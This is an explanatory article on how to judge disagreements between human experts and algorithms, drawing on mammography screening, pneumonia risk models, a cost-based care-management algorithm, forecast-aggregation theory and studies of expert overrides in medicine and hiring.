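# When a human expert and an algorithm disagree: how to judge which is right

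## Are the expert and the algorithm answering the same question?

Human experts and algorithms increasingly judge the same cases. Software reads mammograms alongside radiologists, judges see risk scores before they decide on bail, and hotline workers see a computed risk next to a report of child abuse. An algorithm here is any fixed or learned procedure that turns inputs into a conclusion, from a scoring formula that a nurse can add up on paper to a large language model. Researchers have compared experts with algorithms since at least 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl did so, and much of their work finds that statistical models can predict better than people. But *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) points out that this work typically assumes the recorded outcome is exactly what the decision-maker cares about.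 When that assumption is wrong, an expert and an algorithm can reach opposite conclusions without contradicting each other.

### A mammogram with two readings

In breast screening, a biopsy can often show whether the expert or the algorithm was right. In the German programme, two radiologists read each woman's images independently. If either finds something suspicious, they and a head radiologist decide together whether to recall her for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened in this programme at 12 sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one of the two radiologists used a program called Vara MG. If the radiologist calls an examination normal but the program has scored it as highly suspicious, the program marks the suspicious region and shows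 an alert that the radiologist must accept or reject.

Radiologists saw this alert in 2,233 examinations. They accepted it in 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 diagnoses of breast cancer. They rejected it in the other 1,156. A person's decision to go against an algorithm's conclusion is called an override. The opposite conflict also occurred. The consensus conference reviewed 8,032 examinations that the software had tagged as normal, and 20 of those women turned out to have cancer.

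Who was right in each of these cases depends on the ground truth, meaning the fact that settles the matter or the best available substitute. For the Scottish GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* defines it as cancer confirmed by histology (the examination of tissue) after surgery or biopsy. GEMINI produced the same sort of conflict as the German study. Medical Independent explains that the software ran in the background on mammograms that human readers had called normal, and radiologists looked again if it highlighted something. But a woman whom every reader has cleared doesn't get a biopsy, so the ground truth is probably missing for most of the 1,156 German overrides, unless the other radiologist flagged the case or a tumour was found later.

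Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a reader flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that the reader clears. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) compared Google's mammography software with the first human reader on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. The software had a sensitivity of 54.1% against 43.7% for the human, and a specificity of 94.3% against 95.2%. Both sensitivities are probably low in part because the study followed the women for 39 months and so counted cancers that surfaced well after the screening. The base rate is how common the condition is among everyone examined. In the German study it was 6.2 per 1,000, which is low enough to have a large effect on how likely each side is to be right when they disagree.

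Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the predicted outcome occurs. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of many women an 80% chance of cancer, about 80 in every 100 of them have it. The target is what an algorithm's makers built it to predict, which may differ from what the expert is trying to judge.

### Four ways to differ

Suppose again that the radiologist calls a mammogram normal and the software flags it. One of them may have misread the images, even though both had the evidence they needed. The radiologist may have been tired and missed a faint shadow, or the software may have mistaken a fold of skin for a mass.

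They may also have had different evidence. The radiologist may know that the woman once had surgery on that breast and that the odd patch is a scar, while the software had only the images. Each conclusion may then be reasonable given the evidence behind it. Two forecasters can both be well calibrated and still give the same woman different chances of cancer, such as 3% and 30%, if one knows more than the other.

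The radiologist and the software may instead have been predicting different things. Screening finds invasive cancers and also ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not left the milk duct and in some women never will. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that screening detected ductal carcinoma in situ in 1.4 per 1,000 women with the software and 0.8 without it. That difference accounts for more than half of the total gain of one cancer per 1,000. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was small enough to be chance. A radiologist judging whether a woman has something that will harm her could in principle dismiss a finding that software trained on biopsy results correctly flags.

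The remaining possibility is that they agree on the probability of cancer and disagree on how high it must be before anyone acts.

We have to decide whether to believe the expert or the algorithm only when one of them has misjudged evidence they share or when they have different evidence. If they are assessing different things, both can be right. If only their thresholds differ, they have no factual disagreement about the patient. Real cases mix these causes, and you can't tell from a radiologist's "normal" which ones apply.

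Both sides can also be wrong, unless they give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, and few expert questions have just two answers. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe a 68-year-old whose symptoms suggest either a severe heart condition or a less urgent stomach or bowel complaint. The doctor suspects the less urgent complaint and plans an outpatient visit, while the hospital's diagnostic software gives a high probability of a cardiac event and recommends immediate admission. The patient might instead have pleurisy, in which case both would be wrong about the cause. It is even easier for both to be wrong when they estimate probabilities. For example, a doctor might estimate 2% and an algorithm 40% when the true rate among similar patients is 15%.

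Agreement doesn't guarantee much either. In the British comparison, the sensitivities of the software and the first reader add up to 97.8%, so even if they had never found the same cancer, both would have missed 2.2% of the cancers. They must have found many of the same cancers, so the share that both missed is a lot larger.

### The same 8%, two decisions

Different thresholds can produce a conflict that looks like a dispute over facts. Suppose the doctor and the software both put a woman's risk of cancer at 8%. The software flags any risk above 5%, and the doctor recalls women only above 10%. The software therefore flags a mammogram that the doctor has called normal, even though their estimates are identical.

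Choosing a threshold means judging how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless recall. Let *B* be the harm that a recall prevents if the woman has cancer, *C* the harm of recalling a healthy woman, and *p* the probability of cancer. Recall is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is true when *p* is above *C* / (*B* + *C*). Setting the threshold at 5% therefore means counting a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as a needless recall, compared with 9 times as bad at 10%.

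Among 1,000 women with a risk of 8%, 80 have cancer and 920 do not. If one needless recall counts as one unit of harm, recalling all of them causes 920 units. If a missed cancer has a weight of 19, recalling them also prevents 1,520 units, so the software's setting makes sense. At a weight of 9 it prevents only 720, and the doctor is right not to recall them. The two policies do equal harm at a weight of 11.5. The images contain no information about whether 19 or 9 is the better weight.

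Some facts bear on where to set the threshold, such as how much earlier treatment helps and how unpleasant the tests are. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton notes that shaving off a mole for a biopsy is a minor matter, whereas a breast biopsy is more invasive, painful and expensive. A low threshold is therefore easier to defend for moles. The rest is a matter of values, and the patient may have her own views.

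The outcome of a single case cannot show which threshold was better. An 8% risk means that about 8 in 100 such women will have cancer, and both sides expected that. If one of these women turns out to have cancer, that doesn't show that the doctor was wrong to send her home.

People also choose and change an algorithm's threshold. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's software went into trial use at 12 British sites, the mammograms there differed enough from earlier ones that the threshold needed recalibration. Such an adjustment could in principle change the algorithm's reading of the same image from suspicious to normal.

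### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

Differences in target are harder to spot, because the algorithm may look excellent on every ordinary test. The best-known example, described by Caruana, Lou and colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), comes from a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One of the methods tested produced readable if-then rules, and one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. Doctors know that asthmatics with pneumonia have a higher risk if they do not get hospital care.

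The rule described the records accurately. Doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. The algorithm had predicted how often such patients die when they receive the usual hospital care, but a doctor deciding whether to admit them needs to know how often they die if they go home. A hospital that sent them home because of their low scores would have withdrawn the treatment that made those scores low.

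Ordinary accuracy testing does not catch this. Researchers set aside some patients, here 4,352 of 14,199, and compare the model's predictions with those patients' outcomes. But the asthmatics among them had gone to intensive care too, so the test counts the asthma rule as a success, and a model without it would probably score a little worse.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.) The project's researchers still judged the networks too risky to use on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining without asthmatics, but they worried because they could not look inside the networks for similar patterns. For example, if pregnant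 women also got more aggressive care, the networks might have learned that pregnancy protects against death. Logistic regression had picked up the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight it gave asthma and change it.

The 2015 paper returned to the data with a model that adds up one curve per feature and a few terms for pairs of features. The model matched or beat the alternatives on accuracy, and it found the asthma pattern again. It also assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more intensive care, but they present this as something to investigate. To correct the asthma pattern, they propose deleting the asthma term or redrawing it by hand. Retraining without the asthma feature can be unsafe, because the remaining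 terms shift when a correlated feature is removed. Wheezing, for example, was also among the 46 features and might have taken over some of the pattern.

In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) described the unrepaired model as correct for actuarial use. An insurer who wants to predict how many asthmatics will die under existing care should leave the asthma term alone. The doctor and the model can both be right about asthma, but the model is still dangerous when used to decide which patients to admit.

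### Cost in place of need

In the pneumonia case, the algorithm predicted the right event under the wrong conditions. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines an algorithm that predicted the wrong outcome. American health systems used it to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and more appointments. Its score was supposed to reflect patients' health needs, but it predicted their total medical spending in the following year.

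The algorithm predicted spending well. The study covered 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at one large academic hospital. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A check of calibration by race against spending, the algorithm's own target, would have found little wrong.

But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Their blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia were also worse. The algorithm predicted spending, and Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest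 several causes, including difficulty in getting to care and lower trust in doctors, but don't settle how much each contributes. Even an accurate forecast of spending was therefore bound to understate the needs of patients who got too little care.

Using the score therefore gave places to healthier White patients ahead of sicker Black patients. In a simulation, the researchers swapped patients around the cutoff until those on either side were equally ill, and the Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same data, changing only the target. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% Black when it predicted active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the problem on its own data from 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined health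 with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with White patients at the same score, by 84%.

The hospital asked doctors to consider every patient above the 55th percentile, which gave them a chance to correct the algorithm, but they corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if enrolment had followed the score without regard to race, and the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%. A doctor who overrode a low score because the patient was plainly very ill would have been right about the patient's need, though the algorithm could still have predicted the cost of care correctly.

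The number of chronic conditions is itself only a stand-in. Health systems would ideally enrol the patients who will benefit most from a care-management programme, and they assume that these are the neediest. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that this gap between predicting an outcome and improving it exists throughout public services. A school, for example, can know which students are likely to drop out without knowing which of them it can help, or how. In one of their examples, a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme that used student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. In another, an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts found weak effects or none.

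At child-welfare hotlines, the worker who takes a call also judges something different from what the algorithm predicts. The worker decides whether the child is at risk, while the algorithms in use estimate the chance that the authorities will later remove the child from home, as De-Arteaga and colleagues explain. Social workers can help many at-risk children without a removal. If the worker sends someone to such a child's home despite a low score, the two may not be in conflict, and the lack of a later removal does not prove the worker wrong. The visit itself may have made the child safer. When the worker screens out a call, there is often no outcome to check, a problem known as selective labels.

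De-Arteaga and colleagues propose training the algorithm on workers' decisions wherever the workers appear to agree with one another, and on recorded outcomes elsewhere. This brings the algorithm's target closer to what the workers are judging. The method works only if agreement among experts is a sign that they are right, and the researchers concede that agreement can equally come from a shared prejudice.

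### When there is no right answer to find

Some disagreements have no ground truth even in principle. Debevoise & Plimpton gives the examples of who should get a job interview and who should get a loan. Rules that require people to review automated decisions often refer to catching "algorithmic errors". The firm rightly objects to this wording so far as it implies that the machine must be wrong whenever it differs from the human. A decision is an error only if it fails to meet some standard. If that standard is the human's own decision, every disagreement counts as the algorithm's error by definition, which assumes the answer the reviewer was supposed to find.

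The two examples are less alike than the firm suggests. Whether an applicant would have repaid a loan is a factual question. The bank cannot observe the answer for applicants it refuses, but it could learn about them as a group by lending to a random few it would otherwise refuse. The answer to "Who deserves an interview?" depends on what the employer values. The employer can replace it with a factual question, such as who would still be in the job and doing well after two years, and then the recruiter and the algorithm can be right or wrong. But the employer still has to decide how long to wait and whether to value performance over loyalty or originality.

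Fine-grained scores can also make an expert and an algorithm appear to disagree when they hardly do. Debevoise & Plimpton borrows an example from David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code*, in which one candidate for a kidney scores 9.542 and another 9.541. A surgeon who prefers the second candidate has not meaningfully overruled the algorithm, because a difference of 0.001 gives no real reason to prefer the first.

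Pozzi and Jongsma go further and question the habit of looking for the side with better knowledge, since medical decisions involve values and attitudes to risk as well as facts. Their point applies to the decision to admit their 68-year-old patient, but less to the diagnosis, because he either has a dangerous heart condition or does not. The hospital should treat the diagnosis and the admission as separate questions.

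### Checking whether a real disagreement remains

Most of this can be sorted out before anyone argues about competence.

1. Find out what the algorithm's makers trained it to predict, over what period and from whose records. The name of the score is a poor guide. The care-management score went by the name of risk, and its unit was dollars.
2. Ask what people did for the patients in the training data. If doctors had already acted on the fact that now lowers the score, as they did with asthma, the prediction holds only for as long as they keep doing so.
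3. Get both answers as probabilities of the same event, before either side applies a threshold. "Normal" and "suspicious" may turn out to be 8% and 8%.
4. Compare the evidence, and where possible show each side what the other had. German radiologists changed their reading in nearly half of the cases in which the alert pointed them to a region. If the expert knows something that the algorithm has no input for, how much weight it deserves needs a test of its own.
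5. Name the observation that would settle the matter, and ask whether anyone is going to make it. For a biopsy the answer may be yes by Friday. For a refused loan it is usually no, and if nobody can name such an observation at all, the argument is probably about what the decision is for.

If the expert and the algorithm still give different probabilities for the same event, under the same conditions and on the same evidence, at least one of them is wrong.

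## Given that they disagree, how likely is each to be right?

Suppose an algorithm is right in 90% of cases and an expert in 80%, and they give opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question. The algorithm's chance of being right this time depends on how often it is right when the expert contradicts it. That rate can be very different from 90%, because the 90% is an average over all cases, and in most of them the expert and the algorithm agree.

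### From overall accuracy to accuracy in disagreements

Let *a* be the share of cases in which the algorithm is right, *h* the share in which the expert is right, and *c* the share in which both are. The algorithm alone is then right in *a* − *c* of all cases, and the expert alone in *h* − *c*. Opposite answers to a yes-or-no question mean that exactly one side is right, so the two disagree in *a* + *h* − 2*c* of all cases. The chance that the algorithm is right, given a disagreement, is therefore

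P(algorithm right | disagreement) = (*a* − *c*) / (*a* + *h* − 2*c*)

With *a* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.8, the share of disagreements in which the algorithm is right depends on *c*. If the two err independently, *c* is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the algorithm is right in 0.18 / 0.26 = 69% of disagreements. If the expert is right only where the algorithm is also right, *c* is 0.8 and the algorithm is right in every disagreement. If they never err on the same case, *c* is 0.7 and the algorithm is right in 67% of disagreements. If we know only *a* and *h*, we can say only that the share is between 67% and 100%.

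The formula can also be written as ½ + (*a* − *h*) / 2*d*, where *d* is the share of cases on which the two disagree. This version is easier to use because you can count disagreements without knowing who was right. It also shows that the more accurate side is always right in more than half of the disagreements, though often in a smaller share than its overall accuracy suggests. For example, if an algorithm is right in 95% of cases, an expert is right in 94%, and they disagree on 4%, the algorithm is right in 62.5% of the disagreements.

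Real figures can be even lower. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave their own answer before seeing an algorithm's. The algorithms were right in 70% to 83% of all judgments but, by the paper's counts, in only 42% to 68% of the disagreements.

### When the condition is rare

These percentages combine cases that only the algorithm flags with cases that only the expert flags. When a condition is rare, the two must be separated. In an invented example, 100 out of 10,000 people have a disease. The algorithm has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, while the expert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96%. Their errors are independent among people with the disease and among people without it.

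| Who flags the case | With the disease | Without it | Chance that it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 72 | 20 | 78% |
| Only the algorithm | 18 | 475 | 3.6% |
| Only the expert | 8 | 376 | 2.1% |
| Neither | 2 | 9,029 | 0.02% |

The "no" answer is right in 97% of the disagreements. The expert is right in 55% of them overall, but that figure doesn't help with any particular patient, because the expert is right in 96% of the cases that only the algorithm flags and 2% of the cases that only the expert flags.

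As with the recall thresholds, the decision to order more tests depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Among the cases that only the algorithm flags, there are about 26 false alarms for every real case, so following them all up is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 26 times as much harm as a false alarm. For the cases that only the expert flags, the ratio is 47.

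The same pair of answers is more likely to indicate disease where the disease is more common. If 21% of the people examined had it, as might happen in a specialist clinic, a person flagged only by the algorithm would have an even chance of having it. Which of the two is more likely to be right can therefore change between a screening programme and such a clinic, even if the sensitivity and specificity of both stay the same.

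If one side flags a case and the other clears it, the flag is less likely to be right than if there were no second opinion. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 0.1% of patients have a disease, and doctor and algorithm each catch 70% of them and wrongly flag 1% of the other patients. If one flags a patient and the other's opinion is unknown, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient, it is 83.1%. If one flags the patient and the other doesn't, it is about 2.1% under the same assumptions.

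### Combining two probabilities

A yes-or-no answer does not show how sure each side is. If both give calibrated probabilities, you can often calculate a third probability that uses the evidence behind both.

The calculation uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a factor that depends on how much more often the evidence appears when the condition is present than when it is absent. If the base-rate odds are *o*, and the expert's evidence multiplies them by *k* and the algorithm's by *m*, then the expert's odds are *o* × *k* and the algorithm's are *o* × *m*. Someone with both pieces of evidence should arrive at *o* × *k* × *m*. This equals the expert's odds times the algorithm's odds, divided by the base-rate odds. The division is necessary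 because both opinions include the base rate, which should count only once.

In the previous section, one forecaster gave a woman a 3% chance of cancer and the other gave her a 30% chance. If the base rate is 1%, the combined odds are 0.031 × 0.429 / 0.0101, or about 1.3, which is a probability of 57%. This is higher than either estimate because both forecasters found reasons to think her risk was above 1%, and their reasons were different. If the base rate is 10%, one forecaster has found evidence for cancer and the other has found evidence against it, and the combined probability is 11%.

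The average of the two estimates is 16.5% whatever the base rate. An average always falls between the two estimates, so it can't reflect the fact that two people have independently become suspicious.

Multiplying odds is valid only if the two sides' evidence is independent once we know whether the condition is present. Among women with cancer, and separately among women without it, the strength of the radiologist's evidence must not help predict the strength of the algorithm's. A patient's account of her symptoms and a blood test might come close to meeting this requirement, but two readings of the same mammogram probably don't.

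The method also needs a base rate, which people don't always have. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) proposes using the average of the two forecasts instead. With forecasts of 3% and 30%, this gives about 6%, whereas a true base rate of 1% gives 57%. The substitute does better over many cases than this example suggests. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) compares such rules with an ideal forecaster who has both sides' evidence and knows how it arose. If the evidence is independent, the mean squared error from using the average as the base rate is at most 0.026 higher than the ideal forecaster's, and the best rules do slightly better. If the evidence may be related in any way, no rule can guarantee a gap smaller than 0.25, and always answering 50%, whatever the two forecasts are, does no worse by this measure.

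One remedy is to estimate from past cases how strongly the two sides' judgments are related. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) built an early model of this kind in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. People and image-recognition programs labelled 4,800 pictures, many blurred by noise, and the people rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Even after allowing for the true label, scores correlated at about 0.7 between two people or between two programs, but at about 0.4 between a person and a program. A person and a program therefore often did better together than two people or two programs, though not when the program was too weak. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts this method to language models and also learns the correlation from data.

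### Shared evidence and shared mistakes

Ignoring a correlation can lead to a large error. Suppose the base rate is 1%, and a doctor and an algorithm both estimate 10% from the same X-ray for the same reason. The right answer is still 10%, because the algorithm adds no new information. Multiplying the odds as if each had separate evidence gives 55%. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect and cite experiments in which people make it.

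In this model, the doctor and the algorithm each see some of a large pool of clues. The overlap is the share of the algorithm's clues that the doctor already has. A doctor who ignores the overlap counts the shared clues twice. If there is little overlap, the algorithm still improves this doctor's decisions. At medium overlap, a weak algorithm makes them worse, and only a sufficiently strong one improves them. At high overlap, it is always better to let the doctor or the algorithm decide alone. If a doctor allowed for the overlap correctly, seeing the algorithm's answer would never make their decisions worse.

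The model also implies that a better algorithm does not necessarily have a lower overlap. If it improves by drawing more clues from the same sources, the share of them that the doctor already knows stays about the same. A new kind of scan or sensor could change that share.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider someone who knows how reliable her own forecasts are and how they relate to the algorithm's, but not how good the algorithm is. She is sure only that its forecasts have at least some minimum positive relation to the truth. If the two sides' errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, she is guaranteed to improve on her own forecast by taking the part of the algorithm's forecast that she could not have predicted from hers and moving a little way in that direction.

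The guarantee is harder to get when the errors are positively correlated. In their main model, the covariance of the errors must be smaller than the product of the algorithm's minimum covariance with the truth and the share of the variance in her own forecasts that is noise. The better her forecasts, the smaller that share, and the less correlated the errors can be for the guarantee to hold. The algorithm may still contain useful information, but without a record of its performance she cannot be sure which way to adjust her forecast.

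Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between people's errors and those of two language models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. It was 0.96 on the ForecastBench forecasting questions and 0.22 on predicting the results of 43 social science experiments. The 0.96 probably overstates how similar human and model judgments are. If an event happens, any forecast below 100% is too low, and if it doesn't, any forecast above 0% is too high, so two forecasters will err in the same direction on nearly every question even if they share no information. The human forecasts also had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice the error from always answering 50%, so they are a poor stand-in for expert judgment.

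The researchers also tried to make the models more useful with prompts meant to change their reasoning, such as an instruction to argue against the obvious answer. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task turned a positive correlation negative, and that one improved the combined forecast slightly.

### Why calibrated probabilities are not enough

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that any fixed rule for turning the two sides' probabilities into a yes or a no, such as siding with whoever is more confident, is less accurate than the *worse* of the two sides in some situations. The only exceptions are rules that essentially always follow the same side. The result holds even when both sides are perfectly calibrated. Campagner and colleagues describe the theorem as being about rules that use only the two sides' overall accuracies,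 but it also covers rules that see both probabilities in every case.

A small example, built on the method of their proof, shows how this can happen. Imagine 34 cases:

| Number of cases | Expert's probability | Algorithm's probability | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 80% | No |
| 3 | 80% | 40% | No |
| 2 | 40% | 100% | Yes |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | Yes |
| 12 | 80% | 100% | Yes |
| 12 | 100% | 80% | Yes |

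Both the expert and the algorithm are calibrated. Across 34 cases, each gives 40% in five, of which two are true; 80% in 15, of which 12 are true; and 100% in the other 14, all of which are true. If each answers "yes" above 50%, each gets 29 cases right. Averaging their probabilities gives at least 60% in every case, so the answer is always "yes" and only 28 are right. Siding with the more confident party also gets 28 right.

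In the top two rows, one side gives 40%, the other gives 80%, and the true answer is always no. Each probability is correct across all the cases where that side gives it, but not across those where the other side disagrees. Someone with a record of past disagreements would soon notice that the answer is always no and get all 34 right, but this couldn't be learned from the two probabilities alone.

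The theorem allows one exception. It is always safe to follow a calibrated side that is completely certain, giving a probability of 0% or 100%. One side can therefore normally decide, with the other stepping in only to correct obvious errors. A probability of 95% isn't enough, because the claim may be true much less than 95% of the time when the other side disagrees. Few experts or algorithms can justify complete certainty about anything difficult.

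The result concerns guarantees of yes-or-no accuracy that hold in every possible situation, so it doesn't show that combining opinions usually fails. If the aim is instead a probability with a low squared error, the average of the two forecasts is never worse than the worse forecaster. Peng and colleagues point out that successful methods of combining opinions rely either on independence or on learning from data how the two sides behave together, neither of which calibration provides. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) reaches the compatible result that someone who knows only that the forecasters are calibrated can never guarantee more than someone who also knows the base rate and how the forecasts arise, and sometimes can only guarantee less.

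To judge whether the expert or the algorithm is more likely to be right, a hospital needs records of past disagreements in which it later learned the truth. It should group these cases at least by which side said "yes" and, if there are enough of them, by how confident each side was. The share of cases the algorithm got right in the matching group is the best estimate of the chance that it is right in the next such case, provided that the hospital did not check the truth mainly when one particular side said "yes".

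### When the two together beat both

Complementarity means that expert and algorithm together are more accurate than either alone. It is easier for the pair to beat only the expert. As *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* observes, a person with a more accurate algorithm can do this by always following the algorithm.

Campagner and colleagues work out what complementarity requires by recording, for each case, whether the person's first answer, the algorithm's answer and the final decision were each right. This gives eight possible patterns. If the person and the algorithm's shared answer always becomes the final decision when they agree, the algorithm can change the final decision only when they disagree. The person then either keeps the original answer or switches to the algorithm's.

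When a person disagrees with the algorithm and keeps their original answer, the final decisions gain one correct case over the algorithm if the person is right and lose one if the person is wrong. So the final decisions are more accurate than the algorithm exactly when people who keep their answer are right more often than wrong, which the paper calls human correction. Likewise, the final decisions are more accurate than the person's first answers exactly when people who switch are right more often than wrong, which is algorithmic correction. Complementarity requires both. If the algorithm is more accurate than the person to begin with, human correction is enough, because final decisions that are more accurate than the algorithm are then also more accurate than the person.

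People sometimes reject an answer that both they and the algorithm gave. When this happens, each of the two gains must be larger than the net loss from these rejections.

These conditions restate complementarity in terms of what happens in disagreements. They don't predict where it will occur, but they show what to count. The next table gives the accuracies that Campagner and colleagues report for the seven clinical studies. The percentages in the last three columns are calculated from their counts.

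| Task | Clinician's first answer right | Algorithm right | Final decision right | Algorithm right when they disagreed | Clinician kept own answer in disagreements | Right when keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 56% | 87% | 46% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 68% | 68% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 68% | 70% | 39% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 57% | 74% | 49% |
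| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 48% | 56% | 83% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 45% | 73% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 47% | 79% |

Algorithmic correction held in all seven studies. Human correction held only in the last three, which were the ones with complementarity. In the spinal study, the gain was large even though the orthopaedists sometimes rejected answers on which they and the algorithm agreed. They were wrong to do so 16 times and right 10 times, but they resolved the disagreements so well that these rejections barely reduced the gain.

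In the four studies without complementarity, the algorithm was more accurate than the clinicians, but the clinicians kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements and were wrong more often than not when they did. They would have made more correct decisions by following the algorithm every time. These counts fit poorly with what Campagner and colleagues call a "dominance trap", in which a strong algorithm can discourage people from correcting it, so that nobody catches its mistakes.

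A simpler explanation is that when an algorithm is more accurate, the person is right in fewer of the disagreements, and those cases are harder to pick out. In the bleeding-risk study, the clinicians' first answer was right in 32% of disagreements. When they chose to keep it, it was right in 39%, so they could tell to some extent when they knew better, but it had to be right more than 50% of the time for keeping it to beat switching to the algorithm's answer. We can't tell from the data which explanation is correct. The paper says that the comparison is not a controlled experiment, and five of the seven studies, including all four without complementarity, used simulated algorithms, which may make mistakes on different cases than a real system would.

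## When experts override an algorithm, how often are they right?

The oldest evidence comes from psychology. In a 1954 book, Paul Meehl compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. In the clinical method, an expert judges the case, perhaps after discussing it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation gives the answer. Grove and Meehl later reviewed 136 studies that compared the two methods and found that the mechanical method was almost always at least as accurate (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*).

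*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues of studies on human health and behaviour, found that mechanical (algorithmic) predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than clinical (expert) ones. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the clinical method in 6% to 16%. In roughly half of the studies there was little difference.

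The usual explanation is that people are good at collecting information but poor at combining it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in 1989 that tiredness, recent experience or the order in which facts arrive can change an expert's answer to the same case, whereas a formula gives the same facts the same weight every time.

This inconsistency makes even an unbiased expert less accurate. Suppose a psychologist weighs the facts exactly as the best formula does on average, but her estimate for any one patient is typically about 10 percentage points above or below the formula's, depending on the day. If these swings are unrelated to the patient, they add 0.1², or 0.01, to her mean squared error, so she is less accurate than the formula even though she has all the information it uses.

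However, most of these studies compared experts and formulas working separately. Someone who overrides an algorithm has seen its answer and chooses when to reject it. An expert who is less accurate than the algorithm overall could still be right in most of her overrides, if she overrides only when she has a good reason. Meehl allowed for this with his broken-leg cases, in which the person knows a rare and decisive fact. To learn how often overrides are right, researchers have to study the overrides themselves.

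### Hiring against a test score

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Half of the workers left within about 99 days, and the firms paid for training that often took several weeks, so they wanted people who would stay. The firms began giving applicants an online test of skills, personality and responses to work situations. An algorithm used the answers to rate each applicant green, yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred.

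The firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, which let the researchers estimate its effect. People hired with the test stayed about 25% longer than people hired without it.

The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager went against the ratings by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions their applicant pool allowed.

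Among managers at the same site with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation above average went with stays about 6% shorter. Sites with many exceptions also gained much less from introducing the test. This suggests that managers did not make exceptions only when they knew something important that the test had missed, because more exceptions should then have led to longer stays.

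The researchers found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people, which could have explained why they accepted workers who left sooner. Data on output per hour covered only about a quarter of the hires, but the estimates were precise enough to rule out anything beyond a very small gain.

A more serious problem is that the data covered hires but not job offers. If every green applicant turned down the job, a manager who then hired a yellow one would appear to have made an exception. The pattern remained when the researchers looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely.

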